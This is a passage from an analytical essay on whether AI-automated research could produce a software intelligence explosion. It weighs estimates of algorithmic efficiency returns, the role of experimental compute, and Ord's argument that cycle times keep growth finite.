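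The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold, and it measures training efficiency rather than the cost of running a model. Under the scaling rule that Eth and Davidson use, a model that needs a sixth of the training compute is smaller by the square root of six, so it costs about 2.4 times less to run. That yearly gain of 0.90 log points puts efficiency returns at 1.04. Applying the same conversion to the three training estimates in Tadepalli's average lowers the result to 0.87. Both results may be too low, because the conversion misses improvements that make models cheaper to run without changing their size. But a sixfold yearly gain in training doesn't show that efficiency returns are safely above one.

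Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. In a comment on the LessWrong version, a reader objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Reducing the compute needed to match such a model is easier than improving on an efficient one.

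The lowest estimate in the table reflects a different problem. Innovations such as the transformer help mainly at large scale, so their measured benefit grows as labs buy more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, this extra benefit would disappear. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. But at the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods might give only a 2.5-fold gain.

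Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. But even a small correction matters when the estimate is 1.07. The difference in Davidson's example would lower it to about 0.81.

The growth of research labour, the other half of the calculation, is no more certain. Tadepalli's range of 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year gives efficiency returns between 0.8 and 1.4. Staff numbers at the leading labs may also be the wrong measure, since labs learn from published work elsewhere. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would imply returns of 4.4. The periods don't match either, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and two of the efficiency estimates cover 2012 to 2023.

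### Anthropic's evidence on algorithms

Labs have better data than outside researchers, and Anthropic released some in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

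This supports the idea that software alone can drive rapid progress, but mostly for the capability condition, which already looked easier to meet. If software accounts for 71% of the growth in time horizons, the top of Tadepalli's range, capability returns rise from 3.45 to about 5.3. Efficiency returns stay at 1.07, because a lab can make its best models more capable without making a given task much cheaper. To estimate efficiency returns better, we would need to know how the inference compute Anthropic's models use for the same research task changes from year to year.

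Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is the feedback loop in Tadepalli's model, though McCandlish described it only as a possibility.

### Adding experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion.

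Tadepalli included experiments in a later analysis of Anthropic's progress, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had attributed about 80% of the acceleration in the company's research to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Tadepalli's analysis puts the share below 50%, because a lab whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy more chips for their experiments.

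The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. A lab in a software intelligence explosion would get only the smaller gain, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute its experiments needed.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose research labour has grown by 0.86 log points a year and computing for experiments by 1.3, a figure Tadepalli cites for growth in spending on computing. With Greenblatt's weights, total research input has then grown by about 1.06 log points a year. The table shows the resulting efficiency returns, which still have to exceed one for an explosion.

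| Yearly efficiency gain | Only AI labour gets cheaper | Experiments get cheaper at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's average) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 0.93 | 1.69 |

Only one of the four combinations allows an explosion. In that combination, efficiency progress matches the higher estimate and experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do.

Other factors that the model omits could make an explosion more likely. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on one task, even though good choices could make all the other research more productive. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, however small. If AI took over every task, the ceiling that people impose would disappear, and the capability condition would no longer apply.

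Tadepalli also assumes that μ, η and β stay constant as technology improves, so that we can infer future returns from past trends. This assumption matters because, as Ord shows, whether growth eventually explodes depends on how the feedback loop behaves at every later level of technology. Measurements over a limited period can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Returns above one are evidence for an explosion, but very weak evidence when the estimate is so close to one.

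### Why cheaper AI doesn't make growth infinite

In Tadepalli's equations, the two conditions that make progress accelerate also make A infinite within a finite time, which Ord calls singular growth. Ord's objection to singular growth in growth models applies here too, because every improvement in the equations takes effect immediately. Each trip around the feedback loop actually takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time.

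The next table compares the two approaches. A starts at one and grows at a rate of A² per three months. In the middle column the feedback is immediate, while in the last column each cycle takes three months.

| Time | A with immediate feedback | A with three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | Infinite | 2 |
| 6 months | | 6 |
| 9 months | | 42 |
| 12 months | | 1,806 |
| 15 months | | 3.3 million |

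If A measures efficiency, the cost of AI work in the last column falls by a factor of more than three million in 15 months. Growth is still finite, because only five cycles fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. Making AI even cheaper, or increasing the gain from each cycle, wouldn't make growth infinite.

For growth to become singular, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many cycles into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. If the cycles instead took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total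 length would increase without limit, and growth would never become singular.

Lower cost alone doesn't shorten the cycle. When the cost of AI work halves, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers, but if the next model takes two months to train, they still have to wait two months. Better software can also shorten training runs and experiments, which Forethought suggests could keep progress accelerating.

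Ord doubts that any of these times can approach zero. An AI may need only seconds to improve the program that lets it use tools, but better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast loops would probably run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress.

If Solomonoff's cycle could never take less than a month, the first five doublings would take almost four years. After that, computing speed would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, until it reached a physical or technical limit. In Ord's version, growth accelerates while AI shortens the cycle, continues at a fast, steady exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

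Growth can be self-sustaining acceleration in Tadepalli's sense without ever becoming singular, as the last column of the table shows. Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and it stayed at that speed, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.
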